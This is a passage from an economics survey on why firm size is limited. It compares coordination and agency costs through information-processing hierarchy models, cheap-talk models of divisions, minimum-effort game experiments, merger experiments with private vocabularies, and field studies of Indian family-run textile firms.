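Suppose head office needs the total of 1,000 sales figures, and a clerk can add two numbers in a minute. One clerk needs 999 minutes. If 500 clerks each add a pair, 500 subtotals remain after the first minute and 250 after the second, and the total is ready after ten. A million figures take only twenty minutes, given enough clerks. The delay is about log₂ n minutes for n figures, because each round halves the number left to add.

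Real clerks also have to read one another's notes. In Radner's model this takes time, so a firm that adds people to finish sooner increases the total amount of work. The efficient networks are hierarchies, though Van Zandt notes that they are irregular, with some people reporting to a boss several levels up. In 1994 Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont modelled a firm that has to process a steady flow of reports. People in their model absorb information faster if they specialise in one kind, so working together is worthwhile when specialising saves more time than reading colleagues' messages takes. The need to keep up with the flow can also make the hierarchy more regular. Neither model determines the size of the firm by itself, because the harm from a delay depends on what changes in the meantime.

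Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, worked out that cost. Their firm has n sales offices and has to forecast total demand each period. People can combine only a few figures at a time, so each forecast can use only a limited number of recent ones. In one illustration, a forecast can use one figure from the last period, two in total from the last two periods, four in total from the last three, and so on. If the firm has 1,000 offices, its forecast must leave out the last ten periods' figures from at least 488 of them. Hiring more staff does not help beyond this point, because the figures still have to be combined into one forecast.

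Suppose that demand varies independently between offices, that old figures eventually become useless, and that the penalty for a wrong forecast is the square of the error. A very large firm then does hardly better per office than a firm that ignores its data, so there is a limit to how large a firm should be. Van Zandt and Radner compared this with a firm that has to pay for its information but can combine it instantly. Under the same conditions, that firm has constant returns to scale, so ten times as many offices cost ten times as much to run. The limit therefore comes from the time it takes to combine the figures.

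Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has two possible projects and picks the better one. All of them can decide in a single round of comparisons. If they merge and look for the best 1,000 of the 2,000 projects, they need at least ten rounds. The merged firm chooses better projects but takes longer. It could avoid the delay by leaving each pair of projects to its old managers, but Van Zandt and Radner would then count it as 1,000 firms, even if one person owned them all.

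Delay does not always limit size, even in this model. If every office faces the same underlying demand plus some local noise, and the penalty depends on the average error per office, a large firm can survey as few offices as a small one does and scale up the forecast. Its average cost then keeps falling as it grows. But delay can limit size even here if the firm must gather figures from all its units before each decision, as earlier models assumed.

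Firms also leave many decisions to lower levels, which have more recent information. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) models a hierarchy in which each office divides a budget among the offices below it. If the number of levels is fixed, the firm's size is limited even if managers are unpaid. If the firm can add levels and managers are unpaid, its size has no limit, because a new head office placed over existing firms always has some useful information, however old. If managers earn any wage, size is limited again. As the firm grows, the information reaching the top gets older, so the head office contributes less to each unit that reports to it, while its wage cost per unit stays the same.

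Van Zandt derives an upper bound on the number of shops,

n < W^(1/ln b),

where W is the managerial wage divided by a measure of how much the shops' circumstances vary, and b is the share of information's value that survives one period. If W is 0.5, the bound is about 740,000 shops when b is 0.95, and about 720 when b is 0.9. A modest increase in the speed of change thus cuts the largest possible firm by a factor of a thousand. As b approaches 1, the bound disappears, which agrees with Kaldor's view that a firm in an unchanging world would need little coordination.

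The models differ more in the shape of the hierarchy. In Keren and Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), the hierarchy that minimises the sum of wages and the cost of delay has wider spans towards the bottom, while Van Zandt's most profitable hierarchies have wider spans towards the top.

Faster managers should make firms larger in Van Zandt's model. But in 1994, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked information technology to smaller firms. Van Zandt and Radner mention this finding and suggest that computers also speed up a firm's competitors, so the firm's information goes out of date sooner. This could well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since the theory can then explain both larger and smaller firms.

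### Experts, specialists and private languages

In the models so far, a larger firm puts more information in front of the people at the top. Luis Garicano's model of 2000 avoids this by sending them only the problems that nobody below can solve. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to managers, who know more and pass on what they can't solve. Suppose that each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them, and that anyone who is passed a problem spends half a day on it. A worker then passes on 0.2 problems a day, so a manager can serve 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 workers. If the managers raise the share of solved problems to 98%, an expert above them can serve 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 workers.

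Routine work in this firm never waits for top management. Adding a second pyramid of the same shape would double both output and cost, so in this example a firm of 200 workers is no less efficient than two firms of 100. Garicano's model explains why firms have levels and how many people each manager can help. It implies a limit on the size of the whole firm only if we also assume, for example, that larger firms meet harder problems or that every hard problem has to reach the same person.

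Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy did include a limit on team size in their 1992 model of how many specialists should share a piece of work. With more specialists, each can become better at a narrower task, but the team gets harder to coordinate. If the benefit per member of a team of n is 12√n and the coordination cost per member is n, the best team has 36 people, because at that size the benefit of further specialisation just equals its cost. If better knowledge raises the 12 to 16, the best team has 64.

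Becker and Murphy's "coordination costs" include conflicts between principals and agents as well as failures of communication. If half the cost in the example came from conflict, value matching would reduce the total cost to n/2, and the best team size would grow from 36 to 144. That size would still be finite, but only because the example assumes that the remaining cost eventually rises faster than the benefit. A limit on the number of specialists who work together is also not necessarily a limit on the size of the firm, because they need not share an employer. A surgeon, for example, relies on the engineers who designed her scanner without working for the same firm.

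In 2007, Jacques Crémer, Garicano and Andrea Prat gave a more specific reason why coordination might get harder as a firm takes on different kinds of work. People who work together develop a language suited to their problems, with precise words for common events and vague ones for rare events. Suppose two plants have electrical, hydraulic and software faults, and staff can remember only two labels for them. When a label covers two kinds of fault, the repairer spends an extra hour finding out which it is. In the northern plant, 80% of faults are electrical, 10% hydraulic and 10% software, so the best code has one label for electrical faults and another for the rest. The repairer then spends the extra hour on 20% of faults. In the southern plant, 80% of faults are hydraulic, so the best code gives hydraulic faults their own label.

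If both plants adopt the northern code, the southern plant loses an hour on 90% of faults, and the average across the two plants rises from 20% to 55%. A shared code is worth having only if the plants gain more than 0.35 hours per fault from working together, perhaps by lending each other repairers. The loss from sharing a code arises even though everyone has the same goal. But it depends on how different the plants are, not on how many there are, so a firm could add a thousand northern plants without changing the code. This fits Coase's suggestion that organising costs rise as a firm's transactions become less alike. A firm can also keep both codes and employ a translator, whose salary is then the cost of variety.

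### Counting the links

A group of n people needs only n communication links if they all communicate through a centre, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, drawing on Malone and Smith (1988). Many people explain the trouble with large groups by counting the links needed when everyone communicates directly with everyone else. That takes n(n − 1) one-way links, which is 90 for ten people and 999,000 for 1,000. If every link takes time to maintain, the time spent on communication then grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

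The number of links therefore grows quadratically when everyone is connected directly, which few large organisations try to do. A single manager receiving reports from 1,000 people would be overwhelmed, but the firm can add layers of managers. If each manager reads reports from only ten people, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, ten senior managers and one head, with 1,110 links in all. However, the extra layers introduce the garbling in Williamson's model and the delay in Radner's.

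But fewer links do not guarantee fewer messages. If everybody has to read what everybody else writes, a centre with 1,000 links must still deliver 999,000 messages. The firm saves time only if the centre summarises, for example by giving each branch a budget instead of the other 999 branches' accounts. A shared standard can have a similar effect. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that software components that all follow a common protocol need one connection each, instead of a custom connection to every other component. They founded a company that builds such systems, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they accept that the quadratic cost returns if the components become more interdependent as their number grows.

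How much a firm's parts affect one another depends partly on its work. A chain of 1,000 bakeries makes few decisions that concern a particular pair of shops. Aircraft designers need to consult one another more, because moving a fuel tank may affect the wiring, the landing gear and the balance of the aircraft. They can reduce this consultation by agreeing early how much space and weight each part may take up, but they then give up some designs that would have been better. A firm may choose quadratic communication to get a closer fit between its parts.

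### What makes the size finite

| Model | Is size limited when everyone shares the same goals? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Geanakoplos and Milgrom | Only with further restrictions | Whether managers can learn totals and whether the hierarchy must be balanced |
| Williamson (1967) | Yes, if garbling alone keeps α below 1 | Every order has to pass through every level |
| Radner; Bolton and Dewatripont | Not without a cost of delay | How quickly information loses its value |
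| Van Zandt and Radner | Sometimes | Whether a good forecast needs fresh figures from every office |
| Van Zandt (2002) | Yes, if managers earn a wage or the number of levels is fixed | Whether the head office is worth its cost |
| Garicano | No, in the simple version above | The firm can copy the whole pyramid |
| Becker and Murphy | Yes, for a team of specialists | Coordination costs eventually rise faster than benefits |
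| Crémer, Garicano and Prat | The variety of work is limited, but not the amount | How much the units' problems differ |

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their assumptions about how adding a level at the top of a firm affects existing work. In Williamson's model, orders become more garbled because they pass through one more level before reaching each worker, so the whole firm becomes less effective. In the models of Geanakoplos and Milgrom and of Van Zandt, the existing offices work as before, and the new head office only moves resources between them. It may contribute almost nothing, but it can't lower profits by more than its own wages.

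People who share the same goals can leave existing offices alone in this way, because managers at headquarters don't want to meddle and managers in the units have no reason to fear that they will. Williamson's limit therefore applies fully only to work that needs a single detailed plan, such as the design of the aircraft. The limit is much milder for the bakeries. The chain stops adding levels when the next head office would not be worth its salary, and if it adds one too many, it wastes that salary and can close the office. Any number of bakeries could then share an owner and a set of goals, although Van Zandt and Radner would no longer call them one firm.

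## Models of divisions with both problems at once

In most companies, each division knows things the others don't and cares more about its own results. Measuring the loss from each problem separately and adding the two figures doesn't work, because people who want different things also tell each other less.

### One loss with two explanations

Suppose a firm sells vans in two countries, and each division chooses a design, which a single number can describe. The designs that would suit local customers best are θ₁ and θ₂, which are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The divisions choose d₁ and d₂, and the firm's loss is

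(d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + (d₁ − d₂)².

The first two terms measure how poorly each van fits its market. The third is the cost of the difference between the two designs, which arises, for example, because the vans can't share parts.

If both managers want the smallest total loss and know both conditions, each moves a third of the way towards the other's ideal, so d₁ = (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3. Each term then averages 2/9, and the expected loss is 0.67. This loss comes from serving two different markets, and neither better motives nor better communication can lower it.

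Now suppose the managers share the goal but can't communicate. Each knows only that the other's condition averages 0, so he hedges by choosing half of his own ideal, d = θ/2. The misfits average 1/4 each and the squared gap averages 1/2, for a total of 1.00.

Finally, suppose the managers can't communicate and each counts only his own misfit and half of the gap, because the other division bears the other half. Each chooses d = 2θ/3. The vans suit their markets better, with misfits of 1/9 each, but the gap rises to 8/9 and the total loss to 1.11. With full information, the same two managers would lose a total of 0.75.

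Conflict alone therefore adds 0.08 to the lowest possible loss, and silence alone adds 0.33. Together they add 0.44, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. A much larger problem arises when an accountant tries to work out how much of a loss of 1.11 shared goals would remove.

The benefit of value matching depends on why the divisions don't share information. If they have no means of communicating, value matching lowers the loss by 0.11, from 1.11 to 1.00. Honest communication would lower it by another 0.33, which is a coordination cost. If the managers could talk freely but stay silent only because they are rivals, value matching also gets them to communicate honestly, and the loss falls by 0.44, to 0.67. This reduction is four times as large, even though the managers make the same decisions in both firms before value matching.

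### What rivals tell each other

Rivals usually reveal something, and Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) worked out how much in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* Their model has the same structure as the van example, with adjustable weights on the gap and on each manager's bias towards his own division. Each condition is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range around zero. The managers communicate by "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify, and the firm can't commit in advance to how it will respond.

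A manager whose condition is 1 wants both vans to have a design of 1. But if his colleague believes a truthful report, he will shift his own design by only 1/4. To get a shift of 1, the manager would need his colleague to believe that the condition was 4. The colleague knows this, so he can't trust an exact figure.

Vague messages can still be credible. A manager whose condition is barely above zero won't claim it is high, because the response would be bigger than he wants. The managers can therefore report truthfully which of several ranges their condition falls into. The ranges get wider further from zero, where managers are more tempted to exaggerate. In the van example, the highest credible message covers the top 93% of the positive range, so it conveys little more than "above zero".

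A neutral head office hears more. It has no first-hand information, but it cares about both divisions, so a manager with a condition of 1 only wants it to believe 1.33. His highest credible message covers the top two-thirds of the positive range, and he can divide the rest more finely. Applying the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to the van example gives these expected losses:

| Goals and decision-maker | No communication | Cheap talk | Full information |
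|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals, divisions decide | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Own-division goals, divisions decide | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Own-division goals, head office decides | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

A telephone line between the divisions would save 0.33 if they shared goals and 0.29 if they didn't. Once they have the line, value matching saves 0.16, or 0.10 if the firm has already moved the decisions to head office. The figure of 0.44 therefore describes the extreme case in which conflict stops communication completely. That can happen even with a telephone line, since a manager who expects nobody to believe him has no reason to say anything informative. Alonso and colleagues assume instead that managers reach the most informative outcome available.

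Alonso and colleagues found that as the gap between divisions becomes more costly, managers communicate better with each other and worse with head office. This is a reason to doubt that the firm then needs head office more, as one might expect from the business historian Alfred Chandler's argument that a company without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a federation of offices. Suppose each division goes from caring half as much about the gap as about its own misfit to caring four times as much. The other division now responds more to what it hears, so a manager wants it to believe 2.25 times the truth instead of four times. Head office, meanwhile, forces a closer compromise, so he wants head office to believe 1.8 times the truth instead of 1.33 times.

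As a result, two similar divisions do better without head office, however costly the gap is, whenever their managers are only mildly biased, which here means putting a weight of up to 17/28, or about 61%, on their own division. The advantage may be tiny, though. At a weight of 60%, the van firm loses 0.696 if the divisions decide and 0.703 if head office does. The result also doesn't hold for every kind of decision. In a later model of production decisions, *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) found that a centralised firm can adapt better to local conditions even when conflicts are negligible and local managers know more.

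### Uneven divisions and unwilling listeners

In *Governing Adaptation*, Rantakari (2008) independently developed a very similar model in which the divisions can differ. He split the loss from conflict into the part caused by biased decisions and the part caused by poor communication. In the van example, when the divisions make the decisions and communicate by cheap talk, biased decisions cause a loss of 0.08 and vague messages a loss of 0.07.

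Biased decisions do limited harm when the divisions are alike. If the gap matters little, they have little to disagree about, and if it matters a great deal, each conforms out of self-interest. In the worst case, the van firm, biased decisions add an eighth to the lowest possible loss. Poor communication is more persistent, because two divisions that badly need a common standard may still argue about which one to adopt.

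Uneven divisions can do far more damage. Suppose that only the second division suffers from a gap, so much that it always copies the first. The first makes its ideal van, and the second's misfit averages 2.00. If they met halfway, the total misfit would be 1.00. Rantakari's remedy is for head office to take over only the first division, which had no reason to compromise. The second can keep its own manager, so the firm relies on second-hand reports about only one market.

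Rantakari also noticed that a manager may prefer not to listen. In the earlier case, each division cares four times as much about the gap as about its own misfit. If the listener learns the speaker's local condition exactly, the speaker's expected loss from that condition falls from 0.80 to 0.25, but the listener's rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The listener loses because he conforms once he knows what the speaker will do, and the speaker can then insist even more on his own design. Conflict can therefore stop two divisions from communicating even when the channel between them works perfectly and the firm as a whole would gain.

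Partly aligning the managers' goals improves their decisions faster than their communication. If each van manager puts 75% weight on his own division and 25% on the other, he is halfway from pure self-interest to value matching. The loss from biased decisions falls by two-thirds, from 0.083 to 0.027, but the loss from vague messages falls by only a third, from 0.072 to 0.047. At 60% and 40%, vague messages cause about four-fifths of the remaining loss. An outsider would see two well-meaning managers who misunderstand each other and would probably blame coordination, although the remaining bias causes the misunderstandings.

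With full value matching, the loss falls to 0.67 whoever decides, because the model assumes that honest communication is free and exact. Team theory instead assumes limits on what people can learn or pass on. The cheap-talk models show that conflict can produce what looks like a coordination failure, but they can't show how often this happens in real firms because they leave out the other causes.

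### Why firms pay managers to disagree

*Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) explains how a firm might deliberately create conflict between two division managers because it needs them to work hard at running their own divisions. Paying both managers according to total profit could reduce the harmful bias each has towards their own division, but it would also weaken their incentive to do that work.

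In their model, two products each have a marketing manager, and the firm can put a single manager in charge of manufacturing both. The manufacturing manager can save money by standardising the products, but they then suit their local markets less well. He must also work to keep costs down, and the firm can reward this effort only through measured results. Because the managers dislike risk, the firm spends least when it pays each of them for the results he affects most.

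Suppose standardising would save anything from 0 to 10, with all amounts equally likely, and would always cost the two marketing divisions a total of 6 in lost sales. The manufacturing manager finds out the saving before he decides.

| Weight on sales in his bonus, relative to costs | He standardises when the saving exceeds | Average gain from combining manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (always) | −1.00 |
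| ½ | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |

A manager whose pay depends only on costs turns a possible gain of 0.80 into a loss of 1.00. Giving sales more weight improves his decisions, but it also makes his pay depend on luck in markets he doesn't run. He wants compensation for that risk, so the firm weakens his incentives overall, and he works less hard on costs. Dessein and colleagues showed that the best contract gives sales some weight but always less than costs, so the manager standardises too often. If a weight of ½ on sales costs the firm 0.45 in lost effort and extra pay, and standardising gains it 0.35, combining manufacturing leaves the firm 0.10 worse off.

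Dessein and colleagues use the term "organizational discount" for the gap between what a merger could gain from perfect cooperation and what it actually gains. They expect the discount to be large where individual effort matters a great deal, and small where the savings are so big that standardising is nearly always right, because a biased manager then seldom makes the wrong choice.

Private information makes the discount larger. If only the marketing managers know how much standardising would hurt sales, they have a reason to overstate the damage. The firm can make them honest by giving them a share of the cost savings, but it then has to weaken their incentive to sell. Sometimes it does better to accept poor communication, keeping the strong sales incentives and letting the manufacturing manager decide without reliable reports. Under value matching the firm would need neither the bonuses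 nor the payment for honesty, so the whole discount is an agency cost, even though what an observer sees is divisions that don't share information.

Dessein and colleagues mention the merger of AOL and Time Warner. The merged company was supposed to sell advertising packages across all its media, but according to press reports at the time, advertising executives in the divisions thought they could get better deals on their own and thwarted the plan. This fits the model, but one famous failure is weak evidence of how often mergers fail for this reason.

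General Motors tackled both problems. Before 1918 its division managers had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the rest of the company did. It then introduced bonuses that also depended on the profits of the whole corporation. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, without taking decisions away from the divisions. Sloan thought the bonus plan was almost as important as the system of coordination in making decentralisation work. Because the company changed both pay and communication, we can't tell from its success how much either change would have achieved alone, but the theory suggests that the committee would have learned less if pay had still depended only on each division's own profits.

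None of these models has more than two divisions or products, so none shows that the loss per division rises as a firm grows. Rantakari prefers to apply his model to how authority is divided within a firm whose boundaries are fixed, because a merger also changes what people want. Adding divisions to the van firm needn't increase the loss that conflict causes each division. Suppose no division can communicate, and each division's gaps with all the others together matter as much as the single gap did with two divisions. The loss per division is then 0.50 with shared goals and 0.56 without, whether the firm has two divisions or two hundred.

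The model of Dessein and colleagues comes closer to explaining a limit on size, because it gives a reason to forgo a merger that looks profitable. But the discount arises only when the firm tries to combine activities. In the model, if one company buys another and leaves its manufacturing alone, the two earn exactly what they would have earned apart. This kind of conflict therefore limits the integration of a firm's divisions more directly than it limits their number.

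## Laboratory experiments in which everyone is paid for the same result

In the van firm, conflict and missing information could cause the same loss, and an outsider could not tell which was responsible. An experimenter can separate the two more easily because she decides what each person earns. If she sets the pay so that the same result is best for everyone, and the group still does badly, conflict is unlikely to be the reason. Economists have run many experiments of this kind, mostly with students, and large groups often do very badly.

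### A game that large groups lose

The best-known test is the minimum-effort game, also called the weak-link game. Each player secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest number that anyone picks. The work of getting a plane ready is similar, since the plane can't leave until the slowest ground crew has finished. In the version used by Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player's pay in dollars is

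0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. If the others all pick 7, a player who picks 6 earns 80 cents instead of 90, so a player would lose money by slacking, whereas a member of one of Holmström's teams would gain.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran the first experiment with this game, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their payoffs were 40 cents higher than Weber's, so nobody could lose money. Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds without talking. From the fourth round on, at least one person in every group picked 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the players did. They earned 70 cents a round when they could have earned $1.30. By contrast, 12 of 14 pairs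 that stayed together reached the best outcome.

Weber combined these results with those of later experiments. By the fifth round, the groups had got this far:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Coordination gets much worse when a third person is added, and with eight people the result is already the worst possible, because nobody can pick a number below 1. The game therefore can't show whether the loss per person would keep rising in a large firm, but it does show that people who can't talk fail to coordinate even in groups as small as eight.

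The players knew the payoffs and were uncertain only about each other's choices, as Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. That uncertainty matters more in a larger group. A player who moves from 1 to 2 gains 10 cents if everyone else has moved up too and loses 10 cents otherwise, so he should move only if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they all have. In a pair, he needs to be more than 50% sure that one other person has moved up, but in a group of 15 whose members decide independently, he needs to be more than 95% sure that each of the other 14 has.

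### What shared values would change

Players in the minimum-effort game agree on the best outcome but rank some of the others differently, so the game isn't quite a case of value matching. Each player worries about losing his own money, and a cautious player ignores what his caution costs everybody else.

Suppose instead that every player wanted to maximize the group's total earnings. Moving up one step would still waste 10 cents if anyone else stayed behind. But if all the others had moved, it would raise the pay of each of the n players by 20 cents, so it would be worth doing whenever the chance that they had all moved was above 1/(2n). The table shows how confident a player must be that each of the others will move for his own move to be worthwhile.

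| Group size | If he cares about his own pay | If he cares about the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 79% | 50% |
| 15 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 99.24% |

Shared values would help small groups a great deal. Four people who cared about the group's total pay would need no more confidence in each other than two people who cared only about their own, and pairs usually succeed. Some of the failure in groups of 15 is therefore probably an agency cost, but we can't tell how much from these experiments, because each player was paid separately. In a group of 1,000, even players with shared values would need to be almost certain of one another. If they all expected somebody to pick 1, each would do best to pick 1 too.

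It also matters what the cost of effort represents. If it is only discomfort, and the shared goal doesn't include comfort, everyone would pick 7 and the problem would disappear. But if a ground crew rushes to finish and the plane still can't leave, the airline has wasted time that the crew could have spent on another plane. People who shared the airline's goals would still have to consider that loss.

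### Growing a group slowly

Large firms manage to coordinate, and Weber suggested this may be because they start small. He had twelve groups start with two players each and grow to twelve players over 22 rounds, almost always by one person at a time. In nine groups, newcomers saw the lowest number from every earlier round before they joined, and everyone knew this. In the other three, newcomers waited in a separate room and saw none of these numbers. Weber also ran five groups that had twelve players from the start.

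The lowest number eventually fell to 1 in all five ordinary groups, and in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had a lowest number of 7 when they reached twelve people, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds at that size. The other four ended up at 1. The comparison includes few groups, and when Weber counted each group as a single observation, a difference this large between the informed and ordinary groups would have arisen by chance almost one time in ten.

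If the result is right, this coordination cost limits how fast a group can grow more than how large it can become. Growth was still risky, since 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest number came in a round when somebody joined. If every arrival carried the same risk, about 90% would have to be harmless for a third of groups to survive ten of them, and at that rate hardly any group would survive a hundred. In Weber's model, players instead become less uncertain with experience, so later arrivals should do less damage, but groups of twelve are too small to show whether the risk falls this way.

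People may also misjudge how fast a group should grow. Weber describes another experiment in which four participants acted as managers and chose when to add people. All four added people too fast at first, and the lowest number dropped. Two started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

Players may manage growth better if they can choose their own groups. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Larger groups could earn more in this version of the game. Large groups with efficient outcomes came to prevail in most of the communities. Small groups seem to have set a norm of full effort first, which initial doubters eventually followed. A firm can do something similar by hiring people who want to join and letting the others leave.

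### Bonuses and messages

Talking is an even cheaper remedy, and players in the minimum-effort game have little reason to lie, unlike the van managers, who gained by exaggerating. A player who intends to pick 1 earns 30 cents whatever the others do, so he gains nothing by persuading them to pick 7.

*It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005) compares talking to employees with paying them more. The experiment had 86 small firms, each with four employees who chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. The employees' bonuses depended on the lowest choice in their firm. For the first ten rounds, the bonus was low and the firms had no active manager. By the tenth round, the lowest choice was zero in 77 of the 86 firms. A student manager then took over in most of the firms and could change the bonus. Some managers could also send their employees messages,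 and some of these could receive replies.

Managers paid similar bonuses whether or not they could communicate, but effort was higher when they could send messages to employees, and higher still when employees could reply. In theory, a higher bonus should also raise effort. At the lowest bonus, an employee must be 94% sure that each of his three colleagues will raise their effort from 0 to 10 hours for it to be worth doing so himself, compared with 71% at a bonus more than twice as high.

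Brandts and Cooper estimated that when a manager asked for more effort, profits in that round rose by about 33%, and that drawing attention to the bonus raised them by about as much. Raising the bonus by one unit slightly lowered profits, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between firms with and without messages, because managers chose what to write, and those who wrote good messages may have been better managers in other ways.

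Managers and employees in this experiment also had a conflict of interest, because every increase in the bonus came out of the manager's earnings. Successful managers told employees they were well paid, "although it is not necessary to actually pay them well". Under value matching, employees would not need to wonder whether such a message was true.

An earlier experiment suggests that bonuses may work partly as a signal. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper 2004), the experimenters raised the bonus in firms that had fallen into low effort and let employees see what all their colleagues chose. Effort rose, but large increases worked no better than small ones, and effort stayed up after the bonus came down again. If employees had been holding back because the reward was too small, a larger increase should have raised effort more. Instead, they seem to have taken an increase of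 any size as a signal to raise their effort together.

Messages don't completely eliminate coordination failure. In the 2005 experiment, 22 firms never got above zero after the tenth round, though some of these had no way to communicate. The firms were also tiny, and Weber cites experiments in which large groups had trouble coordinating even though they could communicate. At least one of these experiments restricted what people could say, so its groups might have done better if they could talk freely.

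### Merged teams with different vocabularies

Communication helps less when people use different words for the same things. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, tested this with teams that could talk freely. Two students had the same 16 pictures of offices. One, the manager, learned which eight pictures to choose and in what order, and described them to the other, the employee. Both earned the same amount, and they earned more the faster they finished, so this task is closer to value matching than the minimum-effort game is.

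The pairs took an average of 249 seconds in the first round and 48 seconds in the twentieth, because they had invented short names for the pictures. One pair called a picture "PowerPoint" after a chart on a computer screen, while others called it "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture after a professor who looked like one of the people in it.

Weber and Camerer then merged pairs in eleven sessions. A manager from one pair described the pictures to her old colleague and to an employee from the other pair at the same time. The average time rose to 130 seconds in the first round after the merger. It averaged 111 seconds over the first five rounds after the merger, compared with 52 over the last five before, and all eleven merged teams were slower. Even the old colleague slowed down, because the manager had to stop and explain names he already knew.

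The merged teams lost time because their members had learned different names, not because they had an extra person. In five other sessions, teams of three that worked together from the start were about as fast as the pairs. Most of the loss soon disappeared, and the merged teams averaged 61 seconds in the last five of the ten rounds after the merger. If each member earned a fixed wage, the merger would cut the wage bill by a quarter, since three people now did the work of four. Weber and Camerer calculated that this saving would make up for the slower work from the sixth round on.

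This kind of coordination cost therefore comes more from merging than from being large. It might last longer in a real company. In the experiment, both pairs had the same pictures, so either set of names would have worked for everyone. In Crémer, Garicano and Prat's model, the two plants have different faults, so practice would not remove the cost.

The students also underestimated how long the merged teams would take. Before the merger, they could see how both pairs had performed, and those left out of the merged team could earn money for an accurate forecast. On average they predicted 69 seconds for the ten rounds, but the actual figure was 86. If people don't foresee coordination costs, those costs won't stop them from merging, though they may regret it later.

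They also tended to blame each other. Employees who had joined a new manager rated their old one 6.7 out of 9 for competence and the new one 4.8. A consultant who interviewed them might have concluded that the firm had a bad manager, although the main problem was that people were using two different sets of names.

The merged teams didn't perfectly match values either. The manager earned the average of what her two employees earned, but each employee's pay depended only on his own time, so the old colleague lost money while the manager explained things to the newcomer. This may have made people more impatient, but it can't easily explain the slowdown, since the manager still wanted both employees to finish quickly.

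### From students to firms

These experiments can show that groups fail even when nobody gains from the failure, which is hard to establish in a real company, but they don't measure how much money firms lose this way. The payoffs were small, but larger ones might not have helped. If every payoff in the minimum-effort game were a thousand times higher, the possible gain and loss from choosing more effort would grow together, so a player would still need to be more than 50% sure that the others would do the same. A player who disliked risk might be even more cautious.

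Experience might matter more than money. In Brandts and Cooper's 2005 experiment, managers in Barcelona did worse than managers in Cleveland, mainly when they could communicate. The two groups wrote different kinds of messages, and a professional manager might know what to write from the start. The merged teams were still getting faster, so more time would probably have helped them, but repetition alone did not help van Huyck and colleagues' large groups.

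The minimum-effort game is also harsher than most work. Brandts and Cooper chose it as a worst case because one person can waste everybody else's effort. A bad week in one bakery hardly affects the other 999 in the chain. Even on an assembly line, where the slowest worker can hold up all the others, the firm can keep a stock of half-finished parts between two stations so that one can keep working for a while when the other stops. The stock costs money to hold, and the firm would need some of it even if every worker shared its goals, because machines break down.

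## Field studies of trust, delegation and distance

Field researchers can't rearrange the pay of a company with 5,000 staff as an experimenter can with a few students, so they look for places where people trust each other more, or where managers can learn about distant plants more easily, and check whether firms there are larger or organised differently. Differences in trust and in the quality of courts should mostly affect agency costs, and differences in communication should mostly affect coordination costs, but most of the studies reflect some of both.

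### Firms that run out of brothers

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants and compared them with a control group. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, lists 17 firms in the sample. The consultants taught 38 practices that are standard in American factories, such as formal quality control, stock records and performance pay. The treated plants raised their use of these practices from about 25% to 63%, according to *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation* (Akcigit, Alp and Peters, 2021).

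Members of the owning family held every senior post in every firm. According to a brief on the study from the International Growth Centre (2011), the number of adult men in the family therefore limited how far a firm could grow. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". This limit also helped badly managed rivals survive, as did heavy tariffs on imports and a shortage of finance for new firms.

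If an owner stays small because he expects outside managers to steal, the growth he gives up is an agency cost. Under value matching, he could hire any competent manager. But distrust of outsiders is probably not the whole reason, because the owners almost always chose men, and a daughter would presumably be as loyal as a son. The evidence on brothers comes from what owners said. The researchers randomised consulting, not the number of male relatives, so they can't tell from the experiment how much a firm grows with each extra one.

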